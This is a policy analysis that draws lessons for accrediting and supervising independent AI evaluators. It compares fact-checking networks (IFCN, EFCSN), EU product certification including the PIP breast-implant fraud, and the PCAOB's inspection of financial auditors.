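An applicant must be legally registered, exist to check facts and regularly publish non-partisan reports on claims of public interest. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* excludes any organisation whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls. State funding is acceptable if an assessor finds that the funder is clearly separate from the editors.

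The applicant then submits evidence on 31 criteria, grouped under five commitments. It explains how it selects claims and what its staff may say publicly about politics, to show that it is non-partisan. To show that its sources are sound, it links to them in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. It also publishes its methods, its corrections policy, and the professional biographies of the people who shape its output.

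Under the commitment on funding, an independent organisation must publish every source that provided 5% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. An organisation with revenue of $1 million has to name anyone who gave $50,000 or more, so the rule works well against dependence on one large funder. It works badly against many small funders with the same interest, because 25 donors giving $40,000 each could supply the whole budget without being named.

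An outside assessor judges the application first. Assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants who know the applicant's country, and IFCN's *The advisory board and our pool of assessors* gives them 15 days. The IFCN pays $350 for each assessment, $200 of it from the application fee. An assessor who spends two full days on the 31 criteria earns about $22 an hour, which is enough to pay for little more than a careful reading of the applicant's website.

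The advisory board then votes. Sixteen of its 20 seats belong to people from certified organisations, and six favourable votes are enough to approve an application. Up to four independent members, who have the least at stake, take part in the board's other decisions but cannot vote on applications. If all sixteen eligible members voted, an applicant could succeed with ten votes against it. The threshold may date from a smaller board, since IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists only nine members from certified organisations, and six of nine is two-thirds. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, one of the organisations that the IFCN certifies.

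Signatories repeat the assessment and peer review every year. They must tell readers how to report a breach of the code to the IFCN, which can ask an assessor to examine a complaint and can remove an organisation from its list. Under the code, an organisation missing from the list is not a signatory, even if its website displays the badge.

Outsiders can follow much of this process because the IFCN began publishing each application and the assessor's recommendation in July 2018 (Poynter 2018). It also tightened some criteria on transparency and neutrality because 42 signatories meeting in Rome had asked it to. Certified organisations have a reason to want higher standards, since a careless member makes everyone's certification less credible.

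### Where the European network is stricter

More than 40 organisations helped draft a separate European code, which they approved in 2022. Organisations that comply with it belong to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), and many also hold IFCN certification. EFCSN's *Code of Standards* is stricter than the IFCN's code on most points, though EFCSN reassesses members less often.

| | IFCN | EFCSN |
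|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | An assessor reports to the board | Two assessors report, and neither knows who the other is |
| Approval | Six votes from board members at certified organisations | Two-thirds of those voting, with more than half of the governing body taking part |
| Published funding | Every source of 5% or more | Main sources, including those above 5%, plus every online platform and public funder |
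| Output required | Regular publication | An average of four original fact-checks a month for a year |
| Renewal | Every year | Every two years |

The network assigns each applicant two assessors who do not know each other, so they cannot agree on a verdict in advance. Assessors cannot work for a member, and the network rotates them so that the same pair never judges an organisation twice in a row. A rejected applicant can appeal to two new assessors. The governing body also asks existing members in the applicant's country for their opinion. These members know the applicant's reputation, but they may also compete with it for funding.

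The European funding rules require both confidential and public disclosure. A member with income of €1 million must tell the assessors in confidence about every source above €10,000. It must publicly list payments of any size from platforms or governments and explain what work the money paid for. It must also publicly list free goods and services worth at least 5% of its net income. If METR followed that rule, it would have to put a value on the free tokens it receives from AI companies to find out whether they reached the threshold.

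The European network also has graded penalties. After hearing the accused member and an outside assessor, the governing body can reprimand the member privately or publicly, suspend its vote or its membership, or expel it and bar it from reapplying for three to five years. Members of the governing body must step aside when their own organisation is under assessment, but the code does not require this when a competitor is.

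### How much the vetting can catch

The IFCN grew from 35 signatories to 81 in its early years, according to Poynter. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, reported that the IFCN received a record 61 new applications in 2023 and had to stop taking more until January 2024. Growth is a poor measure of rigour, because a lax network would also attract applicants. The rejection rate would be more informative, though a low rate could mean that assessors are lenient or that weak organisations do not apply.

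When the Serbian fact-checker Istinomer applied to the European network, EFCSN, in 2023, both assessors rated it compliant on independence. One wrote on the network's members' site that, judging from Istinomer's work, "it is obvious that donors don't have influence" on editorial policy. That may well be true, but an assessor who reads only published articles cannot see the stories that a donor persuaded an editor to drop.

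The European code acknowledges that neither the assessors nor the governing body has the power to verify what members declare about their ownership and funding, so the network opens a case only if information emerges that a declaration was false. Peer certification of this kind depends on journalists, rivals and disgruntled employees to expose lies. Fact-checkers work in public and have many critics looking for mistakes, but an AI verifier works inside a company, where few people could notice a false declaration and most of them would be bound by confidentiality agreements.

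In 2019 the IFCN investigated an established member, the French organisation Science Feedback. Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, had claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and Science Feedback had rated the claim false. It had not told readers that two of the doctors who reviewed the evidence held positions in groups that campaign for abortion rights. Four Republican senators complained to Facebook, which withdrew the rating while the IFCN investigated. The IFCN found that the failure to disclose fell short of its standards, but it let Science Feedback keep its status.

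The outcome was defensible because the undisclosed ties did not make the medical conclusion wrong, and expulsion would have been a harsh penalty for a first offence. But critics could still see it as a network protecting a member. A public reprimand from people who did not run fact-checking organisations would have been harder to dismiss.

### How certification became a ticket to Meta's money

In December 2016 Facebook, now Meta, launched a programme in which outside organisations checked posts on its platform. It accepted only organisations the IFCN had certified, so it did not have to judge for itself which were neutral. It began paying the fact-checkers in 2017, which made certification worth money. The sixteen board members with a vote on applications were also deciding which organisations could compete with their own for Meta's contracts.

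Maher (2025), in *Meta fact-checking partner calls end of scheme 'a backwards step'*, reported that Meta paid in proportion to the number of fact-checks. Payment by volume does not reward a lenient verdict, as an auditee's fee can, but it pays more for ten easy claims than for one difficult claim that takes just as long. The sums were large for small charities such as Britain's Full Fact, which in 2023 received £373,510 from Meta and £522,632 from Google, its two largest contributors. The 5% disclosure rule let readers see that dependence but did not reduce it.

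On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by its users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Two days later IFCN's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (2025) replied that Meta had consistently praised the certification standards it was now disregarding. Meta's staff, not the fact-checkers, had decided which posts to label or show to fewer people, and Meta had exempted politicians from checks. These points answered the accusation of censorship well, but Meta did not restore the contracts.

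The fact-checkers kept their certification but lost this income, because the certification had only ever earned them money while one customer, Meta, was willing to accept it. Politics may also have played a part. Donald Trump, then about to take office, said that Meta's decision was "probably" a response to threats he had made against Zuckerberg. His remark proves little about Meta's motives, but it suggests how a government could weaken a verifier it has no power over, by pressuring the company that pays the verifier.

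Government money became scarcer in the same months. The Trump administration froze US foreign aid in January 2025 and then canceled many grants to independent media abroad, including fact-checkers. The IFCN's past funders include Meta, Google, the US State Department and the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds. A fact-checker with money from both Meta and the US government would have looked well diversified under the 5% rule, yet both sources became unreliable within weeks.

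Other platforms were also withdrawing from fact-checking. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) reviewed their commitments under a voluntary European code. In January 2025 Google and Microsoft dropped their fact-checking commitments, and TikTok made its own conditional on what other platforms did. The number of items fact-checkers reviewed for LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, fell from 252 in its first report to 106. Meta was still working with 29 European organisations that September, though it had said it would keep the arrangement under review. The EFCSN has a stake in the matter because it wants platforms to pay its members, but its account of the commitments rests largely on the platforms' own filings.

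AI verifiers could easily end up in the same position. According to its October announcement, Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. These companies will want an easy way to show that an evaluator is independent, and a certificate would provide one. If only two or three companies accept the certificate, any one of them could make it nearly worthless by no longer accepting it. The certifier should therefore take no money from those companies, and their contracts with certified verifiers should require at least a year's notice before ending.

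### Governments as fact-checkers, imitators and border guards

In April 2023, India's government issued rules that let it appoint a fact-checking unit to identify false or misleading online content about the central government's business. Platforms that left such content up risked losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the rules in the Bombay High Court. Two judges split in January 2024, and the court struck the provision down in September after a third judge sided with the challengers. It found that the rules violated the rights to equality and free speech, and that terms such as "fake" and "misleading" were too vague.

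The government's press office had been publishing fact-checks since 2019 and could continue. The new unit was dangerous because of the legal penalty for platforms. Similarly, a government laboratory can publish its own tests of AI models without threatening anyone's independence. But it would threaten that independence if the law forced companies or private verifiers to accept its conclusions about the government's own systems, or about a company the government wanted to protect.

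In 2025 the Russian state news agency TASS and partners launched an imitation of the IFCN called the Global Fact-Checking Network, a name that differs from the IFCN's by one word. Another founder, ANO Dialog Regions, was already under US sanctions over Russian influence campaigns. The new network has its own code and members, and a reader who sees its badge may mistake it for the IFCN's. The IFCN's bar on state control would exclude an organisation run by TASS, but no rule can stop a government from starting a rival network. Publishing applications is a partial defence, because readers can look up who assessed a member and what evidence the assessor had.

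The United States put pressure on individuals. In December 2025 the State Department told consular staff to examine whether applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas had worked in fields including fact-checking and content moderation, and to refuse anyone they judged complicit in censoring Americans. A fact-checker in India or Brazil who hoped to work in the United States now had a reason to leave the job off a CV, or not to take it. AI evaluation would be more exposed to such a policy than fact-checking, because many of its specialists are foreign nationals and the leading companies are American.

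Full transparency can also make such pressure easier. The European network lets its governing body keep details of a member's owners and funders confidential if publishing them could lead to violence. An AI certifier should have a similar exception for assessors' names, so that a government or company cannot easily single out the people behind an unwelcome report.

### AEF-1 compared with the IFCN code

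The nearest equivalent of the IFCN in AI is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR is also a member. In December 2025 the Forum published its first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed the standard's conflict-of-interest clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The table compares those clauses with the IFCN's.

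| Subject | IFCN code | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The whole organisation | One evaluation |
| Who judges compliance | An outside assessor, then the board | The evaluator, which fills in the checklist |
| Control | No editorial control by a state, party or politician | No organisational or financial control by the company under evaluation |
| Funding | Publish every source of 5% or more | Disclose shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator |
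| Staff | Publish biographies of key people; keep out of public advocacy | State whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor |
| Other conflicts | Disclose relationships that could influence a fact-check | Disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |

The IFCN's clause on control covers states and politicians, and AEF-1's covers the company under evaluation. An AI verifier needs both, as well as protection from control by the company's rivals. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching the AEF-1 clause. Part of his example is real. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public record does not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any influence over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds shares, AEF-1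 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI.

The staff question has the most obvious gap, because it covers only people who work for the verifier and the AI company at the same time. One of the evaluators on an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still correctly answered "No" to this question on its checklist. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and METR did not mention this on the checklist.

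METR deserves some credit in the first case, since it disclosed the job talks itself, on the page that Bak-Coleman cites. AEF-1's general clause on potential conflicts also covers much of what the specific questions miss, but it leaves evaluators to decide for themselves what counts as a conflict. Specific questions exist because people are bad at judging their own conflicts. Disclosure was also too weak a remedy here, and the evaluator should have left the assessment.

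Other fields have written better questions. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and two American heart associations, which treat a tie to a competitor's product as relevant. AEF-1 could ask whether anyone on the evaluation has worked or consulted for the company or a competitor in the past four years, or has discussed a job with either. It could also ask about evaluators' siblings and parents. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company and whose father has invested in it and also funds the evaluator. He says no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

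The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make payments that depend on its findings. The letter refers to frontier AI companies in general, so the conditions also cover rivals of the company being evaluated. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator the same month. Accenture uses Claude Code heavily, so it would probably fail the condition on commercial business. Anthropic could still hire it, because the letter is not binding.

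The IFCN code is in some ways a poor model for AI, because it relies on readers being able to repeat a fact-check from its sources. A certifier of AI verifiers has to know more about how each verifier works, and it learns very little from a checklist that the verifier completes itself. At a minimum, someone outside the verifier should compare a sample of checklists with employment records, contracts and declared shareholdings.

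### Whether one body should accredit and pay

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit AI evaluators and provide funding. It complains that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. The complaint is fair even in the case of METR, which takes no fee but has access only if a company grants it.

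The proposal would fix some of what went wrong with Meta's programme. Evaluators would not lose their income because one company changed its mind, and a funded clearinghouse could pay for serious checks instead of $350 assessments. The proposal would also save scarce experts from answering the same questions for both an accreditor and a funder.

But an evaluator that displeased the clearinghouse could lose its accreditation and its income together. Whoever appointed the clearinghouse's leaders would have great influence over the whole field, and a government or group of companies would need to capture only one organisation. Meta, by contrast, could not revoke a fact-checker's IFCN status, so a fact-checker that lost Meta's money could still use its certification to win other work.

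It would be safer for one body to accredit evaluators against published criteria and another to assign work among all those accredited, partly at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. The body that assigned the work could not exclude an evaluator for a harsh report, and the accreditor would have no money to withhold. The drawback is that there would be a second organisation to staff and protect. If the field is too small for two bodies, the clearinghouse should at least let an evaluator keep its current contracts while it appeals against a loss of accreditation.

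### Whether twelve evaluators can discipline one of their own

Members of a peer network have mixed motives when one of them cheats. They may want to expel the offender because it damages everyone's reputation, but a public expulsion would also reveal that the network had certified a cheat, so they may prefer to deal with the matter quietly. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how well the members know one another. In the IFCN, board members from Argentina or the Philippines can judge a complaint against a Norwegian organisation that they seldom meet and do not compete with.

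Members of the AI Evaluator Forum are much more closely tied to one another. Bak-Coleman found the same names on several members' boards. A METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce, which chairs the Forum. Members also share funders and hire from the same companies. Suppose the Forum adopted the European network's two-thirds rule and the accused member stepped aside. If the other eleven all voted, expulsion would need eight votes, so four members friendly to the accused could block it. If members with close ties to the accused also stepped aside, only five or six organisations might be left to decide, and some of them would be competing with it for access.

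Expulsion also works poorly in such a small field. Expelling METR, for example, would have no effect if companies kept giving it access, and if they stopped, the world would lose a large part of its capacity for examining frontier models. Members who know this will hesitate to expel anyone, which gives evaluators less to fear. In the formula for false passes, the penalty for being caught would be small even when the chance of discovery was high.

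Lighter penalties would be easier to use. The Forum could publicly reprimand an evaluator, bar it from assessing a particular company for a year, or make it pay for an independent repeat of its recent tests. None of these would shut down an organisation, so members would have less excuse for ignoring a peer's violations.

The bigger change would be to take the vote away from the peers. The IFCN bars its independent board members from voting on applications. An AI network should do the reverse and leave admission and discipline to people who neither work for an evaluator nor hope to, such as retired auditors, accident investigators and judges. Evaluators would still explain the technical evidence, because outsiders may not be able to tell a reasonable shortcut from a fraudulent one. Similarly, the heart associations that Bak-Coleman cites already let a panel member with a relevant financial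 tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

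## Accrediting and supervising verifiers, with lessons from product certification and financial audit

A verifier can become careless or compromised years after a network admits it, so someone has to keep checking its work and be able to revoke its right to verify. Product certification divides this task among a chain of separate bodies, while US financial audit gives most of it to one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

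### The chain behind a product certificate

The chain starts with a standard, usually written by a committee of manufacturers, officials and other experts. A certifier checks a product against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Accreditation bodies from different countries also assess one another through peer evaluation. State market surveillance authorities look for dangerous goods already on sale.

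| Body | What it checks | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | A product, or the manufacturer's system for controlling quality | The manufacturer's certificate |
| National accreditation body | The certifier's competence and impartiality | The certifier's accreditation |
| Accreditation bodies of other countries | The national accreditation body | Their recognition of the accreditations it grants |
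| Market surveillance authority | Goods on sale | The product, by ordering it off the market |

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, has strict rules on impartiality. A certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on how to pass. It must keep checking for threats to its impartiality, including from its owners, finances and staff's relationships. The people who examined a product cannot decide whether to certify it. A group representing a balance of interests must oversee the certifier's impartiality, and it can go to the authorities or the accreditation body if managers ignore its advice.

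ISO/IEC 17011 sets similar rules for accreditation bodies. They may not sell certification themselves, they must reassess each certifier at least every five years, and they can suspend, narrow or withdraw an accreditation.

Neither standard forbids a company from paying the certifier that audits it, and the certifier in turn pays the body that accredits it. That second payment does less harm in the EU, where each country has a single non-profit accreditation body, so a certifier that fails an assessment can't easily switch to another.

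EU law requires manufacturers of riskier products to get a certificate from a notified body. Member states designate these bodies and can withdraw the designation. A medical device company can hire a notified body in any member state, and one certificate lets it sell the device throughout the EU.

### How TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. The fullest account of their dealings is a 2023 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In February 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP submitted its implant design for examination, and TÜV Rheinland approved it 19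 days later.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors, some from a French subsidiary, visited the breast implant manufacturer PIP about once a year and told the company in advance. They reviewed documents, including the purchasing department's records. A lower court found that they had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) replies that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products.

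The approved design used a medical gel from a supplier called Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved gel of its own. Staff deleted purchases for the unapproved gel from the company's database and hid the gel whenever they heard that an audit was coming. But they did not falsify the Nusil records, which showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

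The fraud lasted more than seven years. Inspectors from the French health products agency exposed it during a two-day visit in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants were prone to early rupture and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) put the number of affected women at more than 400,000 in 68 countries, though many reports gave a number closer to 300,000. French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

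### What the courts decided about the certifier

PIP had no money left, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it of wrongdoing in 2015. A German case about the same implants reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act when it had evidence that a device might break the rules.

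The remaining dispute was over what counted as evidence. TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody would compare gel purchases with implant production unless they already suspected fraud. The comparison was complicated because PIP bought many materials, kept stocks and made several kinds of implant. TÜV Rheinland also pointed out that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009.

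In May 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected these arguments. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the missing gel was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors. Calling Nusil to ask how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the problem. A large stock could explain a year without purchases, but the auditors could have asked to see it.

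The compensation is less settled. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each, about €40 million in total. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not prove they had the certified model. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix court had blamed TÜV Rheinland for certificates from April 2001, before the fraud began.

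The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as one of PIP's victims, as the company stresses, but a certifier can be both deceived and negligent. The French medical journal Prescrire reports that the Cour de cassation noted a closeness between PIP and TÜV's French subsidiary, where auditing had become mixed with managing the financial side of certification.

An AI auditor could make the kind of comparison that TÜV Rheinland didn't make. A company hiding a training run would probably delete that run's records, but it might leave its electricity bills and overall computing records unchanged. If those showed far more computing than the declared training runs and products could explain, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. Auditors should also be able to arrive unannounced, since a company could prepare for a scheduled visit by tightening a filter or pausing an experiment.

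Liability is a slow way to discipline a verifier. The Cour de cassation ruled 13 years after the fraud came to light, and a large certifier could survive that long in court. Most AI evaluators are small nonprofits, which would probably close before a ruling and leave the victims without compensation.

### The fake hip and the European reforms

In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether notified bodies would approve a dangerous product. They invented a Chinese manufacturer and wrote a file for a metal hip implant, closely modelled on one that its maker had recalled because it shed metal into patients' bodies. A Czech notified body was prepared to certify it. The reporters needed only one lenient body, because its certificate would have been valid in every member state. For the same reason, an accreditor has to worry most about its weakest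 auditor if AI companies can choose which accredited auditor to use.

European officials tightened the system. From 2013, a team from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority when it assessed a notified body, so that no government could approve its own certifiers without outside scrutiny. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. The recommendation created no new legal obligations, but a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required every notified body to apply for designation again. According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the PIP case heavily influenced the Regulation.

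Many bodies failed to get the new designation or did not apply for it. About 80 bodies could certify medical devices in 2012, but only 20 had the new designation when the Regulation took effect in May 2021. The number had recovered to about 50 by 2025. Some of those that left were presumably the weak bodies that the reformers wanted to remove, but the remaining bodies had to take on their clients while applying much more demanding rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed more than 8,000 applications under the Regulation and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. Getting a certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months.

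Hospitals faced losing devices they relied on, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Many devices therefore stayed on sale for years longer under certificates from the system the reforms were meant to replace.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, routine audits could be less frequent, and notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason. Manufacturers' complaints about cost and delay are well founded, and the first two changes seem reasonable for low-risk devices. The third is harder to defend because TÜV Rheinland thought it had no reason to visit PIP unannounced, and a routine surprise visit would have protected patients from that mistake.

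### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

After Enron, Congress gave the PCAOB the power to register audit firms, write their standards, inspect their work and punish them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 232 firms and 930 audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*.

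Inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, mostly those that look risky, and read the auditor's working papers. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, so an audit can be deficient even if the client's accounts were correct. The most serious failures go into Part I.A of a public report, and the share of inspected audits in Part I.A is the firm's deficiency rate.

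The four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that the firms' combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023. It fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the counts for each of the six firms the PCAOB inspects annually.

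| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

Ernst & Young attributes its improved inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026). He estimates the odds that the four firms' improvement is due to chance at about 1 in 14,000, and the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published no study of the improvement, although it had published one on a smaller improvement the year before.

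Kramer suspects that the firms got some findings removed. A firm sees its draft report and has 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB. It can then ask the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version before publication. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date, but in 2026 Ernst & Young's came two months after the first two reports. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young. Neither agency has said whether the three recused themselves.

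Kramer admits that this is speculation, and there are other explanations. The inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a change in how they choose could lower the rate even if audit quality and the inspectors' leniency stayed the same. The acting chair announced in 2025, before most of the current board arrived, that early results for the largest firms were better. The PCAOB still faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

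Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps drafts and challenges secret. This secrecy is a design flaw regardless of what happened in 2026. A supervisor of AI auditors should publish how many findings its inspectors proposed, how many its board removed, and why. It could do that without revealing anything confidential about an AI model.

### The stolen inspection lists

Around 2014, PCAOB inspectors were finding serious failures in roughly half of the KPMG audits they examined. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Over the next two years, people inside the PCAOB leaked more lists to the firm. One of them, according to the SEC, was hoping for a job at KPMG. To improve the firm's inspection results, KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

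The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner learned that one of the firm's audits was on a list and reported it. KPMG dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on training exams.

An inspection of past work is worth little if the auditor knows which files the inspector will open. A supervisor of AI auditors should choose its samples at the last moment, pick some of them at random, and tell very few of its own staff which files it has chosen. Its staff should be banned from joining audit firms they recently supervised, just as auditors are banned from joining companies they recently assessed. Auditors should have to lock their working papers when they publish a report, so that any later change leaves a record.

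### Pressure from the government since 2025

The PCAOB depends on the government for its survival. In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee advanced a measure to abolish it, end the fees that fund it, and give its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The House passed the measure as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on what such a bill may contain, struck it out. The PCAOB survived because of a procedural rule that would not have stopped an ordinary bill.

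The PCAOB's opponents had more success cutting its budget. The PCAOB is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, much like the levy that would suit AI verifiers, but the SEC must approve its budget. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the fees fell from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026 and that the PCAOB planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. The White House budget office also applied an automatic cut of $20.6 million under a law that limits federal spending. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that much deeper staff cuts were under consideration.

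Better inspection results became an argument for the cuts. Christina Ho, then a board member, asked in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* why falling deficiency rates should not lead to a smaller budget if rising rates had justified a larger one. Her logic is consistent, but tying the budget to deficiency rates gives a supervisor that wants more money a reason to find more failures, and gives its opponents a reason to welcome lenient inspections. An AI supervisor's budget should depend on how many audits it has to inspect, not on what it finds.

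The current board has also begun to change the rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In November it created five specialised enforcement units, according to Bramwell (2026) in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, and its supporters can cite them as evidence that it still intends to punish violations.

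Most importantly, the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to shift their focus to each firm's quality control system and use individual audits mainly to confirm how that system works. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* reports his argument that a handful of audits reveals little about a firm and that most audit failures come from bad systems. He promises that inspectors will still read individual files, perhaps more of them.

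There is a good case for focusing inspections on quality controls, but TÜV Rheinland also concentrated on the quality system of its client, PIP, and that system looked fine on paper. Findings about individual audits are public, while many criticisms of quality controls stay confidential, so the public could learn less even if inspectors learn more. The change will be safe only if Logothetis keeps his promise about the files.

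### What an auditor of auditors would inspect in AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are. This analysis could start before any law passes.

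An inspector could begin by choosing a few finished audits and reading the evidence behind them, as PCAOB inspectors do. AI has few agreed standards for how hard an auditor should try to draw out a dangerous ability, but an inspector could answer many questions without such standards.

| Evidence | Question for the inspector | Needs a settled standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs and the model's identifying code | Did the auditor test the version that the report names? | No |
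| Drafts and the company's comments | Did any conclusion change after the company saw it, and why? | No |
| Employment and shareholding records | Were the conflict declarations true? | No |
| Raw results beside the published wording | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Partly |
| Choice of tests, and the time spent on them | Did the auditor try hard enough? | Yes |

For the last question, the supervisor could require each auditor to publish its methods before it starts and then follow them. It could also send a second team to test the same model, as the back-checks in Gujarat did for pollution, and investigate large differences. Over several years, its published decisions on which differences were excusable would form a rough standard. In 2003 the PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors, temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards and then replaced them gradually.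 An AI supervisor could do the same with the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, although it covers the conditions for an evaluation much better than the quality of the testing.

Repeating tests is also the best protection against empty paperwork. Ho complains that PCAOB inspectors fault auditors who can't document a procedure, even when the auditor reached the right answer. Supervisors need documents because they can't inspect work that left no record. But a supervisor of AI auditors that read only documents would encourage them to spend their time writing documents, and it would still miss a dangerous ability that every well-documented test had failed to detect.

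To repeat a test, the supervisor needs the same version of the model. Companies replace models quickly, so they would have to keep each audited version, with its safeguards and settings, for perhaps two years. The supervisor's inspectors would also see the secrets of every company whose audits they checked, which makes the supervisor a more attractive target for thieves and foreign intelligence services than any single auditor. To limit this risk, inspectors could do most of their reading on the companies' secure premises and take away only their notes.

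### How strict accreditation could leave too few auditors

Suppose a country required accreditation for every AI auditor from a fixed date, and all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum applied. If only a quarter were ready in time, like Europe's notified bodies in 2021, there would be three accredited auditors. Suppose also that five developers each released four major models a year, and the supervisor wanted a second team to repeat a fifth of the audits. That would make 24 audits a year. If each audit took a team two months, three auditors with one team each could do 18, and the backlog would grow by six a year. Companies would then have to delay their models or release them without an audit, and legislators would face heavy pressure to extend the deadline.

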